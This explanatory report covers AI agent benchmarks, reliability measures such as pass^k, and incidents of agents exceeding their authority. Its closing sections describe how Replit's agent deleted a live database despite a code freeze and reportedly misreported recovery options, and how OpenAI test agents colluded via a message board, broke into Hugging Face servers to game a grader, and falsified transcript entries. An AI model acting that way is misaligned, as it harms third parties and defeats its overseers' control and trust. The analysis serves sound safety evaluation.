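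More effort doesn't seem to explain it either. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, while unlabeled scores come from each model's highest setting. A lower setting could still help if the test had a spending limit, because the agent would be less likely to run out of money halfway through a video. Fable 5.2 also costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, so the same budget would buy 25% more tokens. That might account for a few extra projects, but hardly for 56.

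Anthropic's table doesn't identify the harness, budget or graders for this row, and refers readers to the model's system card for methods. Who graded the work could matter a great deal. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. It ranked the models correctly but passed far too much work, partly because it couldn't use the software well enough to find flaws like GPT-5.5's fake bathroom. Scale AI's research arm runs the human grading and accepts requests to evaluate new models, so it may well have graded Fable 5.2.

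If so, a real improvement is believable. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, 3D worlds and animations, which make up much of the benchmark. It also scored 73.4% on a chart-reading test, against 44.8% for Fable 5.1, and a model that sees better can check more of its own work. But Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and only half as much as Fable 5.2 on the RLI, so good vision alone isn't enough for a high RLI score.

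The pass mark probably made the improvement look larger than it was. In another project from the July update, the client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but it still fell short of professional work because the prongs holding the stone were crude. If many of Fable 5.1's failures were near misses like that, slightly better finishing could turn dozens of them into passes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes the RLI score alone as proof that the model can handle "previously impossible tasks", but any near misses would be tasks that Fable 5.1 had almost completed.

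Even at a 41.3% success rate, a client would reject most of the work and still have to pay for it. Dividing the July budgets by the success rates gives a maximum cost per acceptable project of $600 for Opus 4.8 and $950 for Fable 5, compared with an average of $633 for the professional. With the same $150 limit, Fable 5.2's maximum would be about $360. The true costs were lower, since the Center set the limits so that most runs would finish below them. Someone would also have to check which projects were acceptable. At launch, this took the evaluators only 11 minutes on average, when they had a professional's version for comparison and there were many glaring errors. A real client would have no such version, and mistakes take longer to find as agents improve.

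### GDPval

OpenAI's own test of paid work, GDPval, gave a very different impression in the same autumn of 2025. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. For each task, the model must produce a specified piece of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation then compare it with a professional's version, without knowing which is which.

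Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results. Experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. It is some reassurance that OpenAI hadn't tilted the test in its own favour that a competitor's model came first. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% on the same measure for GPT-5.2, which completed 2.5% of the projects on the RLI.

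Partial credit doesn't explain the difference, because both percentages count work that people judged at least as good as a professional's. Context and revision don't explain it either, because the two tests are similar in both respects. GDPval supplies the material a task needs and gives the model one attempt, with no feedback on a draft. The RLI also supplies everything in advance and forbids questions, and at launch it had no critic. These are limitations of both tests, because finding the right file or interpreting a vague complaint is often a large part of a job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results, so scores would probably fall if the models had to find it themselves.

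The length of the work probably accounts for little of the gap between models' results on the RLI and on GDPval, even though RLI projects take people more than twice as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI projects by human working time, models did about as well on the long ones as on the short ones, or slightly better. Models may be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet they may finish coding work in minutes that takes a person hours. A time horizon like METR's would therefore be meaningless on the RLI.

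The gap between the GDPval and RLI results probably comes mostly from the kind of work, so GPT-5.2 could be good at legal briefs and very bad at bathroom designs. GDPval consists largely of research, writing and office documents, which a language model can produce directly and reread. Most RLI projects require something else, such as an animation or a building plan, and RLI excludes several kinds of writing by design.

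The graders' instructions may also matter. An expert comparing two documents can prefer the clearer one despite a mistake in it, whereas an RLI evaluator has to fail work that a client would refuse. RLI evaluators also know which version is the professional's, and their training covers common AI faults. This knowledge can't have made much difference when agents were submitting empty files, but it could matter more for a ring that is nearly good enough.

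The two styles of test still rank different models first. Mowshowitz points out that Opus 5.5 remains ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a variant in which a judge rates the finished work, although Fable completed almost twice as many RLI projects. The GDPval-AA result is probably more relevant to someone who mainly needs reports, and the RLI result to someone who needs product animations.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra without a GDPval result. The launch post doesn't explain why, and instead features AutomationBench, the test of office workflows. GPT-5.2 had already scored 71% on GDPval nine months earlier, which may have left too little room to show off a new model. The omission makes it harder for customers to compare Astra with OpenAI's earlier models on the kind of documents they pay people to write.

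### From a commission to a job

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could replace a whole profession. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with their changes of mind, and neither test includes this work.

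The freelance market is also changing, while the RLI's projects stay fixed. Most of the projects with a known date are from the past five years. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers, but the finding still suggests that clients may stop commissioning what agents do well and start paying people for something else.

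Epoch AI has tried agents on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Unlike a freelance brief, these tasks require the agent to gather much of the context itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and Astra scored highest, averaging 65% on a scoring guide based on what Epoch expects of its staff. The same two models had completed about a fifth of the projects on the RLI. But the 65% is partial credit, and an employee who did two-thirds of each task would leave a colleague to finish every one. Hong repeated the exercise with six models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and none of them, including Fable 5.2, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

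## Success on every attempt

An employer expects someone who processed a refund correctly on Monday to do it correctly again on Tuesday. Most benchmark scores can't show whether an agent would, because they are averages over many tasks. An agent that scores 90% may fail the same tenth of the tasks every time, or fail each task one time in ten. The difference matters a lot to a company that handles the same few kinds of request thousands of times a week.

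### Two agents that average 90%

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. Programmers already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. That measure makes sense when automated tests can pick out the program that works, but success on other attempts doesn't help a passenger whose flight the agent cancelled by mistake.

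To estimate pass^k, testers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. The estimate is then

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent succeeds on six of eight attempts, for example, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 54%. Squaring six-eighths instead gives 56%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

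Now take two airline agents that both average 90% on ten kinds of request. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every kind. Its chance of handling the same request correctly eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. The predictable agent always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%. Every agent with the same average falls somewhere between them, because for an average success rate $a$,

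$$a^k \le \text{pass}^k \le a.$$

The predictable agent is easier to deploy. The airline can try each kind of request a few times, discover that the agent always gets group bookings wrong, and send those to its staff. With the erratic agent, any request might go wrong, so the staff would have to check all of them. Sending group bookings to staff only works if the airline can recognise them when they come in. If the failing requests have nothing visible in common, the airline will mostly find out about them from customer complaints.

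One advantage of the erratic agent is that retrying helps. If the airline can tell good work from bad, a second attempt at each failure raises the agent's success rate to 99%, while the predictable agent stays at 90% however often it tries.

### A hundred steps at 99%

The same multiplication applies to the steps within a single run. If each step has a 99% chance of going right and any error ruins the job, an agent has about a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of finishing a hundred-step job. To finish 90% of such jobs, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

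Critics of agents often make this calculation, but it leaves out repair. An agent that books the wrong room, reads the confirmation and changes the booking has lost a step or two, not the whole job. If it notices and fixes a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of finishing becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.01\,(1-r)\right)^{100},$$

which is about 90% when $r$ is 0.9. Raising the share of errors that an agent repairs from nothing to nine-tenths therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many errors.

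*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well multiplying the success rates of separate subtasks predicts success on a whole job. The researchers, who work at Postman, a company that makes tools for connecting software, gave 19 models jobs in simulated web services with up to 20 linked subtasks. The models passed 93% of the subtasks when they did them separately, which would predict a pass rate of $0.93^{20}$, or 23%, on 20-subtask jobs. They actually passed 61% of those jobs, or 74% excluding the jobs that no model ever passed. The researchers' own comparison multiplied the rates for the particular subtasks in each job, and the actual pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than that product.

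Repair is probably only part of the explanation. Few subtasks really depended on one another, and the median successful run on the 20-subtask jobs used only 14 calls, so agents could evidently skip some of the work. The experiment is good evidence that multiplying per-step success rates is too pessimistic, but weaker evidence that agents fix their mistakes well.

### τ-bench and its successors

In τ-bench, an agent works for an online shop or an airline. It can look up and change records, and it must follow a policy document. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

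When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state and checks that the agent told Davis both amounts. The simulated customer words things differently each time, so repeated runs test whether the agent can handle the same request however it is phrased. The program can miss some violations. For example, an agent can still pass if it issues the return without asking Davis to confirm it.

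The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, averaged 61.2% on the 115 shop tasks and 35.2% on the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was under 25%. One common mistake involved a rule that a customer can exchange items from an order only once. The agent sometimes exchanged the first item as soon as the customer mentioned it, and then couldn't exchange the second. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, GPT-4o's shop score fell by only 4.4 points, so it had apparently been relying mostly on common sense.

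These results are now mainly of historical interest, and auditors later found errors in 24 of the original test's 50 airline tasks. The test also relies on simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that people behaved differently from simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. Real customers may be vaguer or angrier, or may change their minds, so a high score doesn't guarantee the same success rate on a real helpdesk.

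*τ²-Bench* (2025) added telephone support tasks, in which the customer must also act, for example by changing a phone setting. GPT-4.1 averaged 74% on the shop tasks but 34% on the telephone support tasks, where pass^k also fell faster than it did on the airline tasks. Models have since improved. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 averages 90% on τ²-bench, with a pass^3 of 82%.

Sierra released the next version of the benchmark in March 2026, adding a bank with 698 internal documents. A task requires information from almost 19 of these documents on average, and some procedures appear only in them, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks at launch, with a pass^4 of 9.3%. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that giving the model exactly the documents it needed raised its average only to about 40%, so finding them was just part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later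 reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%.

At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores are averages, and the page doesn't report pass^k, so readers can't tell from it whether the leading models repeat their successes.

Sierra also tests agents that talk to customers on the phone. In March, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks with realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. Mishearing one letter of a confirmation code often ruined a call. Barres, who helped create the newer versions, wrote in May that voice agents had closed most of their gap with text models that don't reason before answering. Those models score about 54%, so a voice agent that matched them would still fail nearly half the time.

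Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of repeated runs in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a study by Microsoft and several universities. They ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. The table's last column shows what pass^k would be if a model had the same chance of success on every task, as the erratic airline agent does.

| Benchmark and model | Average | Attempts ($k$) | pass^k | Same chance on every task |
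|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench shop, GPT-4o | 61.2% | 8 | under 25% | 2% |
| τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 3 | 82% | 73% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 | 86% | 3 | 76% | 64% |
| τ-knowledge bank, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 4 | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| τ-knowledge bank, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 4 | 20.6% | 2% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | under 0.1% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | under 0.1% |
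| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 20 | 10.9% | under 0.1% |

Every model did better than its figure in the last column, because each model's success rate varies widely between tasks. Claude Opus 5 is fairly predictable. It succeeded on all 20 attempts at nearly half the tasks, and these account for most of its average. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, is much more erratic. It succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%. On the 78% where it succeeded only sometimes, its success rate averaged 52%. Somebody filming a demonstration of Qwen could make it look nearly perfect by trying each task a few times and keeping the successes.

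The same contrast appears among the strongest models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a November study of difficult programming tasks, gave each model five attempts at every task. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra only 36, but Astra solved 15 on all five attempts and Opus only 9. A programmer who can check the results well should therefore probably choose Opus, and one who has to rely on a single attempt should choose Astra. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), which has 25 tasks, Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, but Opus succeeded on all eight attempts at six tasks and Gemini at none.

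### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measure these in twelve ways. The first version, in February 2026, covered 14 models (according to the team's announcement, *New Paper*), and the final version covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The final version uses the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing the web and working with files.

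Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. One of its measures uses the agent's success rate $p$ on each task over five runs:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \text{average over tasks of } (2p - 1)^2.$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it. With unlimited runs, the predictable airline agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. The other three measures of consistency compare the kinds of action an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it uses.

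Robustness means coping when conditions change. To test it, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. For rewording, the score is the success rate with new wording divided by the original rate, with a maximum of 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\ 1\right).$$

Predictability is about whether the agent knows when it has probably failed. After each task, the agent states its confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome $y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main measure, based on what statisticians call the Brier score, is

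$$\text{predictability} = 1 - \text{average over tasks of } (q - y)^2.$$

Under Brier scoring, an agent that is 90% confident and wrong loses 0.81 on that task, while one that is 60% confident and wrong loses 0.36. The score combines two abilities that can also be measured separately. Calibration is whether an agent succeeds on, say, 80% of the tasks on which it is 80% confident. Discrimination is whether it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check.

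Safety, in this study, covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how bad the results are. If $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of tasks without a violation, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ falls from 1 towards 0 as violations become more severe, then

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on the project's results site, gives GPT-5.5 0.936 for compliance and 0.400 for harm. Its safety score is therefore $1 - 0.064 \times 0.6$, or about 0.96, which is high even though the agent broke a rule in about one task in sixteen. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average can make a rare disaster look unimportant.

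Their main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. On Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, accuracy ranges from 13% to 79%, while the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. Agents handled broken tools well but often faltered when a request was reworded. Small models were frequently at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

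The finding rests on measures that deliberately exclude how often an agent succeeds, so it doesn't show that agents have hardly become more dependable. An agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. On GAIA, an agent with 26% accuracy has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one with 76%. pass^k, which counts both accuracy and consistency, has risen quickly, more than doubling between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on Sierra's banking tasks.

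Rabanser and colleagues reply to a related objection, that a good enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a perfect model, but argue that current models are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. The reply is sound and gives a good reason to look at the separate measures instead of the overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this, with a minimum for each measure that the company sets before testing.

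Discrimination is the most worrying of the separate results. Calibration has improved, but on GAIA the most accurate agent scores only 0.57 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than chance, while the least accurate agent scores 0.73. These results may vary with the software around the model, since the study used one harness per benchmark. The sample of 26 airline tasks is also very small. Still, if an agent succeeds on 79% of tasks but its confidence barely separates those from its failures, the user has to check much of its work.

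### The march of nines

In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy predicted that making agents work would take about ten years. He based this on his five years working on self-driving cars at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% has three. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and he thought Tesla had gained two or three nines while he was there.

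If he is right, a company whose demonstration works 90% of the time, but whose customers need 99.9%, has done a third of the work. Each additional nine also brings a smaller benefit than the last. Over 1,000 tasks, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents only 9 failures.

The rule is a rough generalisation from one difficult project, and Karpathy offered no measurements. METR's formula, which gives a much shorter time horizon at 80% success than at 50%, implies something similar. Each nine adds about 2.3 to the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so if that logarithm rose steadily, every nine would take about equally long. But the shape of the formula's curve is an assumption, and nobody has good data on agents at 99.9% success.

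Showing that an agent has reached the next nine of reliability gets harder much faster than Karpathy's rule suggests. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 test runs without a failure. For 0.1% it needs about 3,000, and for 0.01% about 30,000. Even 20 attempts per task, the number Li and colleagues made, are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that always succeeds.

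Patel objected that self-driving was slow because mistakes on the road can do so much harm, and because engineers first had to build basic perception and common sense, which language models already have. Karpathy answered that a coding error can also be catastrophic and that models still have many gaps. He agreed that anything purely digital is far easier to deploy than a car.

Karpathy was also setting a high standard, since by "agent" he means something like an employee, as Willison (2025) noticed, whereas Willison means a model that uses tools in a loop. Karpathy told Patel that he already used coding agents every day and found them extremely impressive. They evidently didn't need many nines of reliability to be useful to him, since he could read what they wrote.

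### What it costs to find a mistake

Many people would reply to Karpathy that users don't need a reliable agent if they can check its work, rerun it when it fails and ask a person to review the important cases. If the check is perfect and the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time reaches 99% with one retry and 99.9% with two, so each additional nine takes one more attempt instead of years of engineering.

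Real checks miss things, however. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$, the check catches a share $d$ of its failures and never rejects good work, and the agent tries again until the check accepts the result. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}.$$

If an agent with a 90% success rate retries until its work passes a check, 5.3% of the accepted results are wrong when the check catches half the failures, 1.1% when it catches 90%, and 0.11% when it catches 99%. Further retries don't lower these rates, because a mistake that gets past the check never triggers a retry. To gain another nine of reliability, the company has to build a check that misses a tenth as many failures, so it faces Karpathy's problem again in designing the check.

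Good checks already exist for formal proofs and for software with thorough tests, and they cost almost nothing to run. Some office mistakes are just as easy to catch. In Wan and colleagues' tests, excluding the jobs that no model passed, 77% of failed runs made all the right changes and went wrong only in the final answer, for instance by leaving out a reference number. A few lines of code could detect a missing number and prompt the agent for it.

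A refund for the wrong amount is much harder to catch. The agent used a valid tool, the tool reported success and the customer got a polite message. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts looked like this from the outside. To discover the error, somebody has to read the order and the policy and work out the right amount, which is most of the original job. The agent's confidence would help if it were reliably lower on the refunds it gets wrong. GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 for discrimination on the airline tasks, which means that in roughly a quarter of random pairings of a success with a failure, it was more confident about the failure. A company that reviewed only the low-confidence cases would miss many mistakes.

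Retrying also requires that the first attempt did no lasting damage. An agent can rewrite a faulty program ten times before anyone uses it, but it can't unsend an email, and in the τ-bench shop it can't exchange items from the same order twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the four dimensions for any system that acts on the outside world. One solution is to have the agent prepare the exchange and wait for the check before it makes the tool call, though the customer then has to wait too.

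Whether human review pays depends on three costs. If a review costs $r$, catches a share $d$ of mistakes, and an uncaught mistake costs $L$, then reviewing every result is worthwhile when

$$r < (1-p)\,d\,L.$$

Suppose a wrong refund costs the airline $200, and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors spends five minutes on each case, at a cost of about $3.30. If the agent is right 90% of the time, each review prevents an average of $18 in losses, well above its cost. If the agent improves to 99%, each review prevents only $1.80 in losses, and the airline should stop reviewing. One refund in a hundred would then be wrong, but the airline would still spend less overall than before.

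If a mistake costs $20,000, as it might in an insurance claim or a payment to a supplier, review prevents an average of $180 in losses per case even when the agent is right 99% of the time, so the company has to keep paying for it. Reviewers may also get worse at catching mistakes as the agent improves, because it is hard to read carefully after ninety-nine correct cases in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues similarly think that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. Coding agents became popular early because a programmer usually looks at the code before anyone depends on it. A 99% success rate could be acceptable for an agent that handles small refunds alone, but even 99.9% may be too low for one that pays suppliers overnight.

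## Agents that went beyond their instructions

An agent can complete a task correctly but do something along the way that nobody allowed, such as reading a colleague's private messages. Most success rates don't reflect this because they depend only on the result. An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems, data and actions that the person giving the task has permitted. People rarely spell all of it out. Someone who asks an agent to move Thursday's design review has obviously allowed it to book a room but not to cancel another team's booking, even if they mentioned neither.

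Agents exceed their instructions for several reasons, and the remedies differ. An agent might delete a meeting because it mistakes the meeting for a duplicate, which better information would prevent. Overly broad permissions can turn a small mistake into a disaster, as when an agent that can edit everyone's calendar clears the wrong one. The owner can fix that by narrowing the agent's access. An agent may also pursue its goal past a limit it knows about, such as by cancelling another team's booking after reading that only that team may do so. More information wouldn't help in that case, and the agent needs either different training or a control that blocks the action.

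### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), told the agent not to change any code without permission. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

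Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). He also accused it of fabricating reports and user data to cover up what it had done. The agent told him that recovery was impossible, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returned a project to an earlier checkpoint and undid database changes. Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back, according to the software writer Vanlightly.

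Nearly all of this comes from Lemkin's own posts. The agent's confession is weak evidence about why it acted, because a model that has to explain itself afterwards writes a plausible account based on the conversation, and "panicked" is what an embarrassed person might say. The screenshots show that the agent could restate the rule it had broken, but not what it was trying to achieve, and no one has identified a goal that deleting the data served.

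Overly broad permissions are therefore the best-supported cause. The freeze existed only as an instruction in a conversation, while the agent could still run commands that destroyed live data. Lemkin had complained that the agent constantly ignored code freezes. Mistaken beliefs may have caused the deletion and probably caused the bad advice about recovery.

Replit's changes fit this diagnosis. The company separated development databases from live ones and made rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. An agent with access only to a development database can ignore a code freeze without destroying customers' records. Replit's chief executive also apologised, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports.

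### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, and turned off the safeguards that limit such attacks in its products.

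Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these looked for another way to pass. They began leaving each other messages in a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software, and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

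OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

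The agents were apparently trying to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected a grader to read their records and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how this grader worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring. But OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read the records, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks.

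A mistaken belief therefore helps explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why they ignored the limits of their task, since they often acknowledged those limits in their written reasoning. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part. One refused because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, but no agent tried to alert a person.

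This contradicts Fortune's (2026) early suggestion, in late July, that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also cited a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may well be right, since at least one agent avoided deleting or restarting servers. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did, while Wijk and colleagues could also read their reasoning.

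Their investigation had serious limits. The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents knew they were out of scope. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests.

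Even so, the best-supported cause by far is that agents pursued their goal past a known limit. OpenAI's findings about training also support this. In one earlier task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took control of more of the computer than it was supposed to, changed the time and earned a reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

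Access was also too broad, since many agents shared the same credentials for the software service. Tighter permissions would have made the break-in harder. But these agents were getting past restrictions, while Replit's agent seems to have faced no restrictions.

### Missed warnings

Agents had started exchanging messages through the software service in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access. It tightened its controls and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

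Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, and the next day it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the work that used the research model's family, but it found one more copy running on 29 July. It also promised stricter isolation, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and changes to training. OpenAI delayed Astra as well, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

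In an update before Astra's release, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. It based this on tests carried out after the incident, in which the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold, and automated review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That is a big improvement, but some agents could still attack if enough are running. If half of all agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold cut still leaves about 50 in every 10,000. In July, a single agent found the Hugging Face passwords that hundreds of others then used.

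### Staying in scope as a launch claim

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, it responded to the incident near the top of its announcement. On a new test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

The test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), uses some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI planted a second, easier-to-reach copy of the flag in a neighbouring system that the agent was not supposed to attack. A well-behaved agent should leave this copy alone however often it fails at its real task. Astra always left it alone, and solved the real task in 1.3% of runs. Sol's rate was 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and 59.6% on a slightly updated version.

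OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, without the cybersecurity safeguards its customers get. It says it didn't train Astra on imitations of this test or of the incident, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in general. The improvement from about half of all runs to none is too large to be due to chance.

The zero says less about rare failures. If an agent oversteps with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing no overstep in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

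$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The system card gives percentages for this test but not the number of runs. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, which implies at least 400 cases, because one case out of fewer would round to a higher percentage. If that figure covers the same runs, Astra's true rate of attacking the planted target could be as high as 0.7%. Two of the other clean results come from tests of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra.

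| What OpenAI tested | Oversteps | Runs | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted target beside a very hard task | 0 | 400 or more (inferred) | 0.7% |
| Misleading notifications (dots) | 0 | 151 | 2.0% |
| Explicit change of permissions during a task (dots) | 0 | 17 | 16% |

These limits apply only to more runs of the same kind. OpenAI's system card also reports a different test of Astra, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The test simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

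The institute's test used only simulated systems, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that they might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real ones. But its perfect score on one test didn't carry over to another that was fairly similar. OpenAI also says its zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit. The fall from 60 to 2 is probably the most useful result for a customer, because a clearer instruction was enough to produce it.

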